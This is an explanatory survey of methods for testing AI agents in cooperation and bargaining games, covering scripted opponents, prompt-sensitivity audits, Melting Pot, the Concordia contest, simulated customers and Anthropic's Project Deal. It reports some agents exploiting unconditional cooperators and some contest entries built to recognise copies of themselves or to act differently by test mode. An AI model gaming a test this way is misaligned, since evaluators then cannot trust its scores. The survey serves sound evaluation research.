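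| Tested agent | x = 0.1, y = 0.1 | x = 0.4, y = 0.1 | x = 0.1, y = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 2.70 | 2.70 | 1.80 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.76 | 1.56 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.25 | 2.73 | 1.74 |
| Grim trigger | 1.40 | 2.60 | 1.40 |
| Always-defect | 1.40 | 2.60 | 1.40 |

No single setting separates all five. Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift earn the same whenever x equals y, as in the first column, where both earn 2.25. In the third column they are 0.18 points apart. A tester who used only the first setting would have mistaken two quite different agents for the same one, which is why a family of probes is needed.

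Grim trigger and always-defect have the same fingerprint wherever y is above zero, because the probe eventually defects at random and grim trigger then defects forever. In a long enough game, grim trigger's early cooperation has no effect on its average score. Their opening moves would distinguish the two strategies immediately.

A tester also has to limit how random the probe is. If x and y are equal and each is above 0.2, an agent earns more by alternating between cooperation and defection than by always cooperating. Defecting against such a probe may therefore be sensible, and it doesn't show how the agent would treat a counterpart that reliably returns cooperation.

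Fingerprints in this exact form suit short programs better than language models, which usually play short games and may change their approach during play. Testers can still use the method on language models if they run repeated games at a few chosen settings and record the moves. They can also add other scripts, such as ones designed to extort or to forgive generously.

### Early tests of language models

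The first studies of language models in repeated games used much simpler scripts. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against one another and against three scripts. One script always cooperated and another always defected. The third tested forgiveness by defecting in the first round and cooperating in the other nine. The researchers called the moves F and J to avoid suggesting an answer.

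GPT-4 never cooperated again after its counterpart defected once. Akata and colleagues reordered the options, renamed them and replaced points with dollars or coins, but GPT-4 still didn't return to cooperation. In case it had not detected that the counterpart was cooperating again, they told it in advance that the other player would defect once and cooperate from then on. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. Constant defection earns the most against a script that never retaliates, so GPT-4 may have been maximizing its score rather than retaliating.

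In another version, the researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, and the model started cooperating again in round three. Because the researchers controlled the counterpart's moves, they could attribute the change to the added information. A live partner might also have behaved differently. The result doesn't show how often GPT-4 would forgive, because the model was set to give its most likely answer every time.

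*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against counterparts that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, ranging from 0 to 1. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds at each probability. None tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the counterpart defected less than 30 per cent of the time, while Llama 3 mostly defected unless its counterpart always cooperated.

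Before drawing conclusions about the models' character, Fontana and colleagues checked that the models understood the game. In every round of three 100-round games, they asked each model about the rules, past moves and running totals, and the models answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100 per cent of the time. An earlier prompt had left out the totals, and Llama 2 had struggled to add up the points itself. The researchers also used a script that always defects to decide how many past rounds to show the models. Defecting is the only sensible reply to that script, so a model that keeps cooperating is probably not following the game. There is usually no known right answer against a live counterpart.

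Using random counterparts makes the main results harder to interpret. These counterparts lie at the edge of Ashlock and Kim's family, where x and y add up to 1 and the counterpart never responds to the agent, so defecting always earns the most points. With the payoffs used above, always-defect averages 3.8 points a round against a counterpart that cooperates 70 per cent of the time, while tit-for-tat averages 2.6 and always-cooperate 2.1. The models were instructed to get as many points as possible in the long run, so Llama 3, which the study calls exploitative, followed its instructions better than the two forgiving models. A tit-for-tat script would have helped to show whether Llama 3 would also have exploited a partner that reciprocated.

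A related problem affects the study's measure of whether a player is *nice*, meaning that it is not the first to defect in a game. A counterpart that chooses its moves by coin toss has a 94 per cent chance of defecting in the first four rounds, so a model that would have defected in round five will nearly always count as nice. The measure works best when the counterpart hardly ever defects.

### Newer models

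Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 often did not retaliate when a counterpart defected. Two of the frontier models Affonso tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always retaliated, but usually returned cooperation. The comparison is rough because the studies used different games and prompts, but the newer models at least seem to distinguish clearly between counterparts that cooperate and those that defect.

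Researchers can also use scripted strategies to interpret a model's play afterwards. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) generated games played by always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, some of them with a 5 per cent chance of a wrong move. They trained classifiers to recognise each strategy from the sequence of outcomes, then used the best classifier to label ten-round games that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played against other language models in English and Vietnamese.

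Huynh and colleagues report that the labels differed between models and between languages, and that language sometimes mattered as much as the model. However, if two models cooperate for ten rounds, the record fits three of the four strategies equally well, and any preference among them comes from the classifier's training data. Random errors can help distinguish the strategies, but if each player makes a wrong move 5 per cent of the time, about 40 per cent of ten-round games between two cooperative strategies contain no error in the first nine rounds. In those games, neither player has a defection to react to. Games against a scripted counterpart that defects on purpose would give the classifier better evidence.

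### When the wording changes the result

A fixed counterpart lets the tester trace a change in the agent's behaviour to its cause. The main objection to scripted tests of language models is that this cause may be something trivial about the prompt.

Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*, describe a study by Steve Phelps and others in which GPT-3.5 played against simple bots after being told to be altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish. The instructions changed its behaviour, but the selfish version cooperated more than the competitive one, and results differed between updates of the same model.

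Ye and colleagues investigated the problem more thoroughly in the audit that compared four scripts with play between copies. Besides the layout of the persona (the instruction to maximise long-term payoff), they varied two other parts of the prompt, again with thirty games per condition:

- The description of the game used standard labels, moral language ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or the language of risk.
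- The history of past rounds appeared as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

The table shows the largest difference in cooperation rate between any two versions of each part, in percentage points. The figures for scripts are averages over the four scripts.

| What changed | Counterpart | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
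| Persona layout | Scripts | 58.9 | 42.9 | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Persona layout | Copy | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Game description | Scripts | 24.3 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Game description | Copy | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| History format | Scripts | 5.2 | 11.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| History format | Copy | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Persona layout had by far the largest effect on GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and a much smaller effect on DeepSeek V3.2. In games between copies of the same model, changing the layout also shifted payoffs by up to 1.48 points a round for GPT-5.2 and 1.49 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 0.14 for DeepSeek V3.2. History format mattered much less. Even its 13.8-point effect on Gemini in games between copies was not statistically significant by the researchers' test.

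The smallest figures in the script rows are probably due to chance. They are averages of absolute differences, so random variation alone makes them positive. If a model's cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 15 points across games, two sets of thirty games played under the same conditions will differ by about 3 points on average.

Averaging can also hide large effects. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, an earlier position paper by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), reports GPT-5.2's payoffs against always-cooperate separately. The model earned 2.00 points a round more when its persona was laid out as a table than when it was written in prose. This is the largest difference possible against that script, so the model must have defected in practically every round of all thirty games with the table and in practically none with the prose.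 With a bulleted persona, it earned 1.46 points a round less than with the table, which means it defected in about 27 per cent of rounds.

GPT-5.2 never exploited a defenceless counterpart in the prose version and always did in the table version, so if a tester used only one version, their conclusion would depend on which one they chose.

The three versions also differ slightly in wording. For example, staying competitive is part of a longer sentence in the prose but has its own line in the list and the table. These differences don't explain the results, because the list and the table use almost the same words, yet two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 23 per cent of the time with the list and 97 per cent with the table.

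Some of the variations in the game description are misleading. The risk version calls cooperation "safer but vulnerable" and defection "riskier", but defection is the safer choice in the prisoner's dilemma, since a defector gets at least 1 point and a cooperator may get 0. A model that changes its play after reading misleading advice hasn't necessarily shown a fault.

The published figures also imply a difference that the researchers didn't set out to test. In the persona experiment, copies of GPT-5.2 with the prose persona cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time. In the game-description experiment, which used the same persona, the moral version raised cooperation by 19.3 points over the standard one, so the standard version produced at most 80.7 per cent. That is at least 17 points lower than in the persona experiment. The standard version and the persona experiment both described the game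 in ordinary game-theoretic terms, but the exact wording differed, which may explain the gap.

The prompt's description of the counterpart also matters. Models playing scripts were told that their opponent followed a fixed external policy, while models playing copies were told that it was another model with the same prompt. With the table layout, GPT-5.2 defected from the first round against the always-cooperate script. Against a copy, its overall cooperation rate was 97 per cent, which means it cooperated in the first round of at least 70 per cent of games. The counterpart's behaviour can't explain this difference, because the counterpart hasn't acted before the first move. The description is the obvious candidate explanation, although the two figures come from separate papers by the same team. Telling a model that it faces a script can therefore distort a test from the first move.

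Because the four scripts followed the same rules throughout, the researchers could tell that the layout had changed the model's behaviour. Their results therefore count less against the scripts than against running one prompt and reporting the result as a trait of the model. This criticism also applies in part to the checks by Akata and colleagues. GPT-4 still refused to forgive when they changed the labels and currencies, but they couldn't have known from this that it would do the same under a new layout.

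### Auditing a scripted test

The remedy that Ye and colleagues propose is to vary the prompt deliberately and limit the conclusion to what survives. They wrote their procedure for simulations of human society, but most of it applies to tests of agents. It has five steps:

1. State the claim, and say what would have to stay the same for it to hold.
2. List the choices that might affect the result, and say which of them ought to matter.
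3. Fix the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the permitted variation before looking at any results.
4. Report the size of each effect and its uncertainty.
5. Classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

The second step makes the results interpretable. A description in moral language might reasonably change how people play, so if it has an effect, the tester learns under what conditions a claim holds. Replacing a list with a table shouldn't matter, and if it does, the claim depends on an accident of presentation. Ye and colleagues therefore classify the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably with its copy as sensitive to implementation. They leave open whether the 6.2-point effect of history format is enough to overturn the claim, since that depends on how much variation the tester decided to allow.

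A full audit of three persona layouts, three game descriptions and four history formats would cover 36 combinations. With thirty ten-round games against each of four scripts, it would require 43,200 moves from each model. The researchers instead changed one part of the prompt at a time, which takes about 12,000 moves but can't show whether the game description matters more under one persona layout than another.

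Ye and colleagues accept that nobody can test everything, so they suggest starting with the choices most likely to produce the claimed effect and trying several alternatives for each. They also suggest using models from different companies before generalizing about language models. The number of checks should match the claim, from a few for a study that only looks for ideas to many for one that recommends a policy.

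A company about to deploy an agent can make a narrower claim, about one model with one particular prompt, including its layout, rather than about how GPT-5.2 behaves under every possible persona. It needs to rerun the scripts whenever someone edits the prompt or the supplier updates the model, because a change that looks cosmetic may turn an agent that never exploits its counterpart into one that always does.

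Testers should also count the replies they can't parse. In both papers, a reply that still made no sense after one retry was scored as a defection. If a new layout makes a model's answers harder to parse, its cooperation rate will fall even though its choices haven't changed.

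## The case for counterparts like those the agent will meet

A test with a scripted counterpart can show how an agent reacts to a defection in round one, but not how often its real trading partners will defect that early or what they will do next. Advocates of realistic testing want a score that predicts how an agent will fare with the parties it meets in use, most of whom will be strangers to it. They therefore want to test the agent against many different counterparts that neither it nor its developers have encountered before.

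Machine-learning researchers train an image classifier on one set of photographs and test it on another, because a classifier can memorise the first set and still fail on new pictures. Agents that train together can similarly overfit to one another. For example, two agents that have learned to pass each other on the left may never collide in training, but then collide with the first unfamiliar agent that passes on the right.

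### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a test suite built on this principle. Each test combines an environment, such as an orchard that several players harvest, with a *background population* of players that the tested agents have never met. The agents may practise in the environment for any length of time, but only with each other.

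Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether they will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The proportion may also change from day to day. Melting Pot tests both situations. In *visitor mode* the background players outnumber the tested agents, and in *resident mode* the tested agents are the majority. A third test fills every place with copies of a single agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

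If there are m tested agents, and Rᵢ is the total reward that agent i can expect with background players drawn at random from their population, the score is

average return = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

The background players' own rewards don't count towards it.

A designer makes a background player by deciding how it should behave, training it with rewards for that behaviour, and then checking it in 10 to 30 games. Some behaviours also need a few lines of code. In a game where players must clean a river so that berries will grow, one background player cleans only if others are cleaning.

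*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version of the suite, which has more than 50 environments and 250 tests. In one visitor test, twelve background players that tend to plant green berries share a field with four tested agents, the visitors, which get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other. Berries ripen faster when more of the plants are the same colour, so they ripen three times as fast in a field of one colour as in a field split equally among three.

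A visitor who eats whatever ripens averages 1.33 points a berry in the mixed field and only 1 in an all-green field, but berries ripen enough faster in the all-green field to more than make up for the difference. By the same rough calculation, replanting part of a green field in red lowers the visitors' harvest unless they can convert more than two-thirds of it, which four players are unlikely to manage against twelve. To do well, the visitors have to notice the local custom and follow it.

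### What the two modes measure

To see how the modes differ, suppose five players each play the ten-round prisoner's dilemma against each of the others. In resident mode, four of them are copies of the tested agent, and in visitor mode only one is. The table gives the tested agents' average payoff per round.

| Tested agent | Resident, with one tit-for-tat | Resident, with one always-defect | Visitor, among four tit-for-tat | Visitor, among four always-defect |
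|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 2.48 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| Always-cooperate | 3.00 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) explain what three of these four combinations are meant to test in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Resident mode with a cooperative newcomer tests whether the tested agents' cooperation is stable, and with an uncooperative newcomer it tests whether their cooperation survives an invasion. Visitor mode among cooperators tests whether an agent can recognise and conform to the group's norms. A visitor among defectors has nobody to cooperate with, so the last column mainly measures how well it limits its losses.

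The invasion test needs the defector's score as well as the tested agents' score. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate are only 0.23 points apart in the second column because three-quarters of their games are against copies of themselves. But the lone defector earns 1.4 points a round among tit-for-tat players, less than they earn, and 5.0 among unconditional cooperators, more than twice what they earn. If players copied whoever was earning most, defection would die out in the first group and take over the second.

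Both Melting Pot papers suggest recording the background players' average return as well, mainly to check whether the tested agents do well at others' expense. Recording it would also expose this weakness.

### Early results from Melting Pot

The agents in the original experiments were small neural networks that learned from the pixels of a simple video game, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but one result still matters for test design. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the group's reward instead of their own. In a few of the games, these agents did about as well as selfish ones in training but much worse with strangers. They had only met cooperators, and defectors took advantage of them. Testing them only in the training games would not have revealed this weakness.

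The later experiments by Agapiou and colleagues, on the second version of the suite, showed how a choice of scale can mislead. Melting Pot rescales returns so that the worst agent, usually one that moves at random, scores 0 and the best, usually one trained on the test itself, scores 1. In a coin-collecting game, the random agent did so badly that all the others appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. For example, if the random agent gets −100 and the best agent gets 10, an agent that gets 0 by defecting scores 0.91.

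### The Concordia Contest

Smith and colleagues applied the same protocol to language models in a contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. The contest used Concordia, a program that simulates social situations in text. Players say in ordinary English what they want to do, and a language model called the game master decides what happens. The contest had five environments, and the designers listed in advance the skills each should require.

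| Environment | What the players do | Skills listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Discuss, then play, short games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, following conventions |
| Pub Coordination | Agree on a pub with friends who have different favourites, when some pubs may be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
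| Haggling | Negotiate fruit prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep working | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages that face raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it, which handled tasks such as memory and planning. For two months they could test their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then scored the agents on 14 new ones, with different settings, numbers of players and background players. Smith and colleagues call this a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls, because the teams had to design an agent without knowing its circumstances or partners.

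In the protocol, an agent's score depends on the proportion of players who end up cooperating. In the contest, a language model gave each player points according to the outcome, and the rankings used the tested agents' own points. The organisers treated the two measures as equivalent because they had designed most scenarios so that an agent does well only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain.

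The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest score possible in each scenario and 1 is the highest. The average was below half the maximum in most scenarios, above half in several and close to 90 per cent in one. Only five of the 25 agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

Smith and colleagues then estimated each listed skill's effect on scores. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. In a separate analysis of individual agents, persuasion was the main skill that distinguished the best agents from the baseline. The lowest scorers were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which in these games means enforcing norms against players who don't cooperate.

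These estimates come from only five environments, which makes the skills hard to separate. Persuasion is listed for every environment except Haggling, and coordination is listed only for Pub Coordination. If each scenario inherits its environment's list, the coordination effect could be due to anything else that makes choosing a pub difficult. The evidence that agents did badly in these situations is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they did.

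### The final round

The top five agents and the baseline then played one another. The table shows their ratings under Elo, a system from chess in which only the differences between ratings matter. The organisers recalculated the ratings for the final, so readers can compare the two columns only by the order of the agents and the gaps between their ratings.

| Agent | Elo with held-out background players | Elo in the final |
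|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

In2ai_megamind led the first round but came last in the final, below the baseline, while taehun_cgcal rose from fourth to first. The drop is less certain than the rise, because three other ranking methods also put taehun_cgcal first in the final but placed in2ai_megamind fourth. The top five were also close in the first round. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 24 points means winning about 53 per cent of the time, so fourth place was not far from first. Still, a change of counterparts was enough to reorder the leaders, even though both sets were new to the agents.

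The contest's absolute scores are weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable than Gemma 2 9B. They may not even show the limits of that model, since several participants reported that their agents had scored much better on the public scenarios, which suggests the agents were overfitted to those scenarios. The model also sometimes produced meaningless output, and participants often saw their agents act differently from what they had said.

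### Who chooses the background players

Someone has to design a background population, and it may not resemble the partners an agent will meet. Holding it out prevents developers from tuning their agents to it, but doesn't make it more realistic. Smith and colleagues based their background players on what they intuitively saw as common human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. If real partners mostly behave differently, an agent can pass every held-out test and still be unprepared for them.

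One reply is for designers to make their choices explicit and cover more of them. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, uses six families of counterpart behaviour. A random process with known parameters chooses the counterpart's economic moves, and a separate layer puts them into words. Each agent plays 100 negotiations against each family in each of three settings, 1,800 in total. The hidden prices and random seeds are the same for every agent, so no agent gets easier opponents by luck. But the six families still reflect the designers' idea of how people bargain.

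Leibo and colleagues reply that anyone can add new tests to an open suite and that background players will improve as learning methods do. Organisers can also let other developers supply the counterparts, as the Concordia final did and MIT's negotiation competition does. However, contestants are not a random sample of future trading partners either.

Contestants may also tune their agents to the protocol. One Concordia entry was built to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, and another was designed to behave differently in resident and visitor modes. In resident mode, where most of the other players are copies, an agent could do well by recognising itself even if it cooperated badly with strangers. The two entries finished 20th and 23rd of 26, so the tuning brought them little success, but a stronger model might use it more effectively. Comparing each agent's resident and visitor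 scores would help to reveal such tuning.

### Tests that reward cooperation by design

Concordia also faces the objection that its scenarios are designed to reward cooperation. A high score shows that an agent cooperates when cooperation is rewarded, which is what the organisers wanted to measure, but it is weak evidence that the agent would protect itself in other situations.

Smith and colleagues did include some uncooperative background players to check for this, and they told contestants to minimise "irrational losses". How much this helps depends on the scoring rule. No agent can achieve joint cooperation with always-defect, so a rule that counted only joint cooperation would give zero to tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and always-defect. Their respective earnings of 0.9, 0.0 and 1.0 points a round do show that always-cooperate was exploited. The contest scored individual outcomes, so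 it could in principle detect exploitation, but an average dominated by cooperative scenarios would mostly hide it. Reporting the uncooperative scenarios separately would fix the problem without changing the test.

### Language models in place of customers

Many tests use a language model to play the person, because people are expensive and slow. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons between simulated and real users were still scarce. Two larger comparisons have appeared since, both using τ-bench. In that test, an agent handles customers' requests to a shop or an airline, and a language model normally plays the customer.

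*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people, recruited to play the customer in all 165 tasks, with 31 language models talking to the same agent. The models were too polite and too similar to one another, gave all their details at the start, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to push back. The agent succeeded more often with the models than with people, and the models rated the service more favourably.

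To compare the models, Zhou and colleagues measured how often customers did various things, such as expressing uncertainty. If people do something at rate H and a model does it at rate M, the similarity is

similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) / (M + H)

A model that does something three times as often as people scores 50. The overall index averages six scores: four for behaviour, one for how well the model's ratings match people's, and one for how well it reproduces the agent's success rate on tasks of different difficulty. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike.

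The component scores are more mixed than the index. GPT-4o was among the worst at sounding like a person, scoring 31.5 for communication style against 87.4 for people. But its error in reproducing success rates was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. An unrealistic simulated customer may therefore be good enough for measuring how often an agent completes its tasks, but probably not for testing how it handles an angry or confused customer.

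Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded in 67.0 per cent of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 was, so a developer could raise the score by nearly nine points without changing the agent.

They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and had people in four countries act as the customer. On the tasks the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with Americans. On those it had passed three times out of five with a simulated customer, it succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time with Americans. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on hard tasks and overestimates them on moderate ones.

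Part of the first gap probably comes from how they chose the tasks. They defined difficulty by the results of five simulated runs, and an agent that succeeds at a task 20 per cent of the time will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Even a perfect simulator would therefore seem to underestimate success on the hardest group. The errors also largely cancel out when averaged over the six levels. Average simulated success is 50 per cent by design, and average success with Americans was 45.2 per cent, a gap of under 5 points, although the typical gap at a single level is about 15.

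The averages also hide differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent. The simulated customers were also a worse guide to AAVE speakers, with a typical error of 20.3 points against 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Choosing a realistic counterpart therefore includes deciding which people the agent will serve, because a counterpart that matches one group well may hide the agent's failures with another.

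In both studies, the human participants were paid to act out a customer's instructions, so they weren't quite real customers either. Customers also mostly want the agent to succeed, so the results don't show whether a language model can stand in for someone who is bargaining against the agent.

### Bargaining with people and with models

There is less evidence about bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that some language models looked like adequate substitutes for people when judged only by overall results, but they traded differently from people, who seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises what is probably the same experiment. People and models created similar total gains, but the models made cautious offers that their partners usually accepted, while people made tougher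 offers that were refused more often.

Two negotiators can earn the same average score by making very different offers. If one asks for 10 points and succeeds nine times in ten, and the other asks for 15 and succeeds six times in ten, both average 9 points. An agent that accepts almost anything would do reasonably well against the first and worse against the second. If the first is a language model and the second a person, a test with simulated partners will overstate how well the agent bargains with people.

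### Correcting a simulated result

Testers can use a small number of people to correct a large simulated test. *Personality engineering with AI agents* describes a design of this kind, which relies on a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the tester runs every task with the simulator and some of them with people as well, and calculates

corrected result = simulated average on all tasks + (human average − simulated average) on the shared tasks

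Suppose an agent succeeds in 70 per cent of 1,000 simulated tasks. On 100 tasks run with both the simulator and people, it succeeds 66 per cent of the time with the simulator and 52 per cent with people. Subtracting this 14-point difference from 70 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 56 per cent. This is more precise than using the 100 human results alone only if the agent tends to succeed and fail on the same tasks with the simulator as with people.

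The correction may also differ between agents. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) introduced faults into simulated users to test whether three existing sets of checks would detect them. All three missed a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others, although this changed the agents' scores and ranks. Language models are known to favour their own output when they act as judges, so a tester comparing agents built on different models should run each one with people rather than apply one agent's correction to the rest.

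### Project Deal

If an agent will trade with other AI agents, language models in a test are the kind of counterpart it will meet, rather than stand-ins for people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market where AI agents traded with each other, which the company set up among its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each volunteer got a Claude agent with a budget of $100, which negotiated on the company's messaging system without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

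The company also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals didn't count. In two of the four versions, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. This random assignment makes the comparison between models fairer than most.

People represented by Opus made about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are 12 to 13 per cent of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same broken bicycle sold between the same two people for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

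Opus agents sold items for an average of $24.18 to Haiku agents and $18.63 to other Opus agents. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 effect that Anthropic estimates for the buyer's model when it compares like with like. Much of the rest may reflect which items the agents happened to trade.

The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals about as fair as people with Opus did, at 4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. With so few people, that split is consistent with either no preference or a moderate preference for Opus. A tester who judged an agent's bargaining by users' satisfaction could easily miss the difference in price.

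Project Deal is more lifelike than a game played for points because it involved real goods and real preferences, but its agents were all Claude models acting for colleagues. No market consisted only of Haiku agents, so the results don't show how Haiku performs when every counterpart is also Haiku.

In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively also had no statistically significant effect on prices or sales, whereas Wang and colleagues got most of the models they tested to accept losses by searching over prompts. The two experiments used different models and games, but they also put very different pressure on the agents. Anthropic's volunteers each gave their agent one set of instructions and couldn't revise it. Anthropic notes that it didn't make its market especially competitive or adversarial, so it found its price differences in trade among well-meaning colleagues, and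 they might be larger in a market that included strangers.

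## The case for scoring agents against a whole field

If an agent's owner knows what counterparts it will face, they can test it against similar ones. Often nobody knows, and testing against any single counterpart favours some agents over others. For example, an agent that always defects scores very well against one that always cooperates but poorly against one that plays tit-for-tat, and neither counterpart is a more neutral test than the other.

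Advocates of field testing therefore have each agent play many counterparts, often the other entrants in a tournament, and combine the results. If u(i, j) is agent i's average payoff against counterpart j, and wⱼ is that counterpart's weight, then

field score of i = w₁u(i, 1) + w₂u(i, 2) + … + wₙu(i, n)

where the weights add up to 1. In a round-robin tournament everyone plays everyone else, and each entrant gets the same weight. This seems fair, but it leaves the mix of strategies to whoever happened to enter. Careful advocates of the method want the tester to justify the mix as well.

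*PieArena* (2026), a benchmark in which language models negotiate business-school cases against one another, gives a further reason for using a field. Models eventually reach the top of a fixed exam, or have seen its questions in training, whereas a competition gets harder as the entrants improve. But an agent's score can then fall from one season to the next even if the agent hasn't changed.

### How copies change the winner

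In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, always-defect led when the field held one each of always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and always-defect. If this field is a tournament in which each entrant also plays a copy of itself, and two more people enter tit-for-tat, always-defect scores (5.0 + 3 × 1.4 + 1.0) / 5 = 2.04 and tit-for-tat scores (3.0 + 3 × 3.0 + 0.9) / 5 = 2.58. The table also shows the results if the two extra entrants choose one of the other strategies.

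| Tested agent | One of each | Three tit-for-tats | Three always-cooperates | Three always-defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 2.47 | 2.04 | 3.48 | 1.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.30 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 1.74 |
| Always-cooperate | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.20 |

Two extra copies of tit-for-tat move always-defect from first place to last, although they add no new behaviour to the field.

A tester can work out exactly when the order changes. If c, t and d are the shares of always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and always-defect in the field, tit-for-tat outscores always-defect when

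1.6t > 2c + 0.1d

If no player cooperates unconditionally, tit-for-tat needs only about 6 per cent of the field to come out ahead. Offsetting each unconditional cooperator takes another one and a quarter tit-for-tat players. Readers who disagree with the tester's mix of players can put their own guesses into this condition.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

The best-known field tests are the two that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. For the first, 14 researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma sent in programs. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. With the usual payoffs, two players who always cooperated got 600 points each, and two who always defected got 200. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points per match. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it could still win the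 tournament because Axelrod ranked the programs by total points.

Axelrod published the results with an analysis and invited entries for a second tournament. It had 63 programs, and tit-for-tat won again. Entrants didn't know how long the games would be. Under the rules, each game had a 0.346 per cent chance of ending after each move, for a median of 200 moves, but Axelrod actually drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair. His report lists only four (63, 77, 151 and 308 moves). In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) worked out from the reported average that the fifth must have been 156.

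Axelrod concluded that tit-for-tat succeeded because it was nice (it never defected first), retaliated at once, forgave quickly and was easy for other players to understand. He also advised players not to envy a partner's score and not to be too clever.

Axelrod also found that a formula based on each program's scores against five of the others explained 98 per cent of the variation in overall scores. In the rerun by Knight and colleagues, scores against the same five explained 96 per cent. A tester on a small budget might therefore need only five well-chosen counterparts. But Axelrod could choose his five only after running the whole tournament, and a different field might need a different five.

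### The entrants who decided the first tournament

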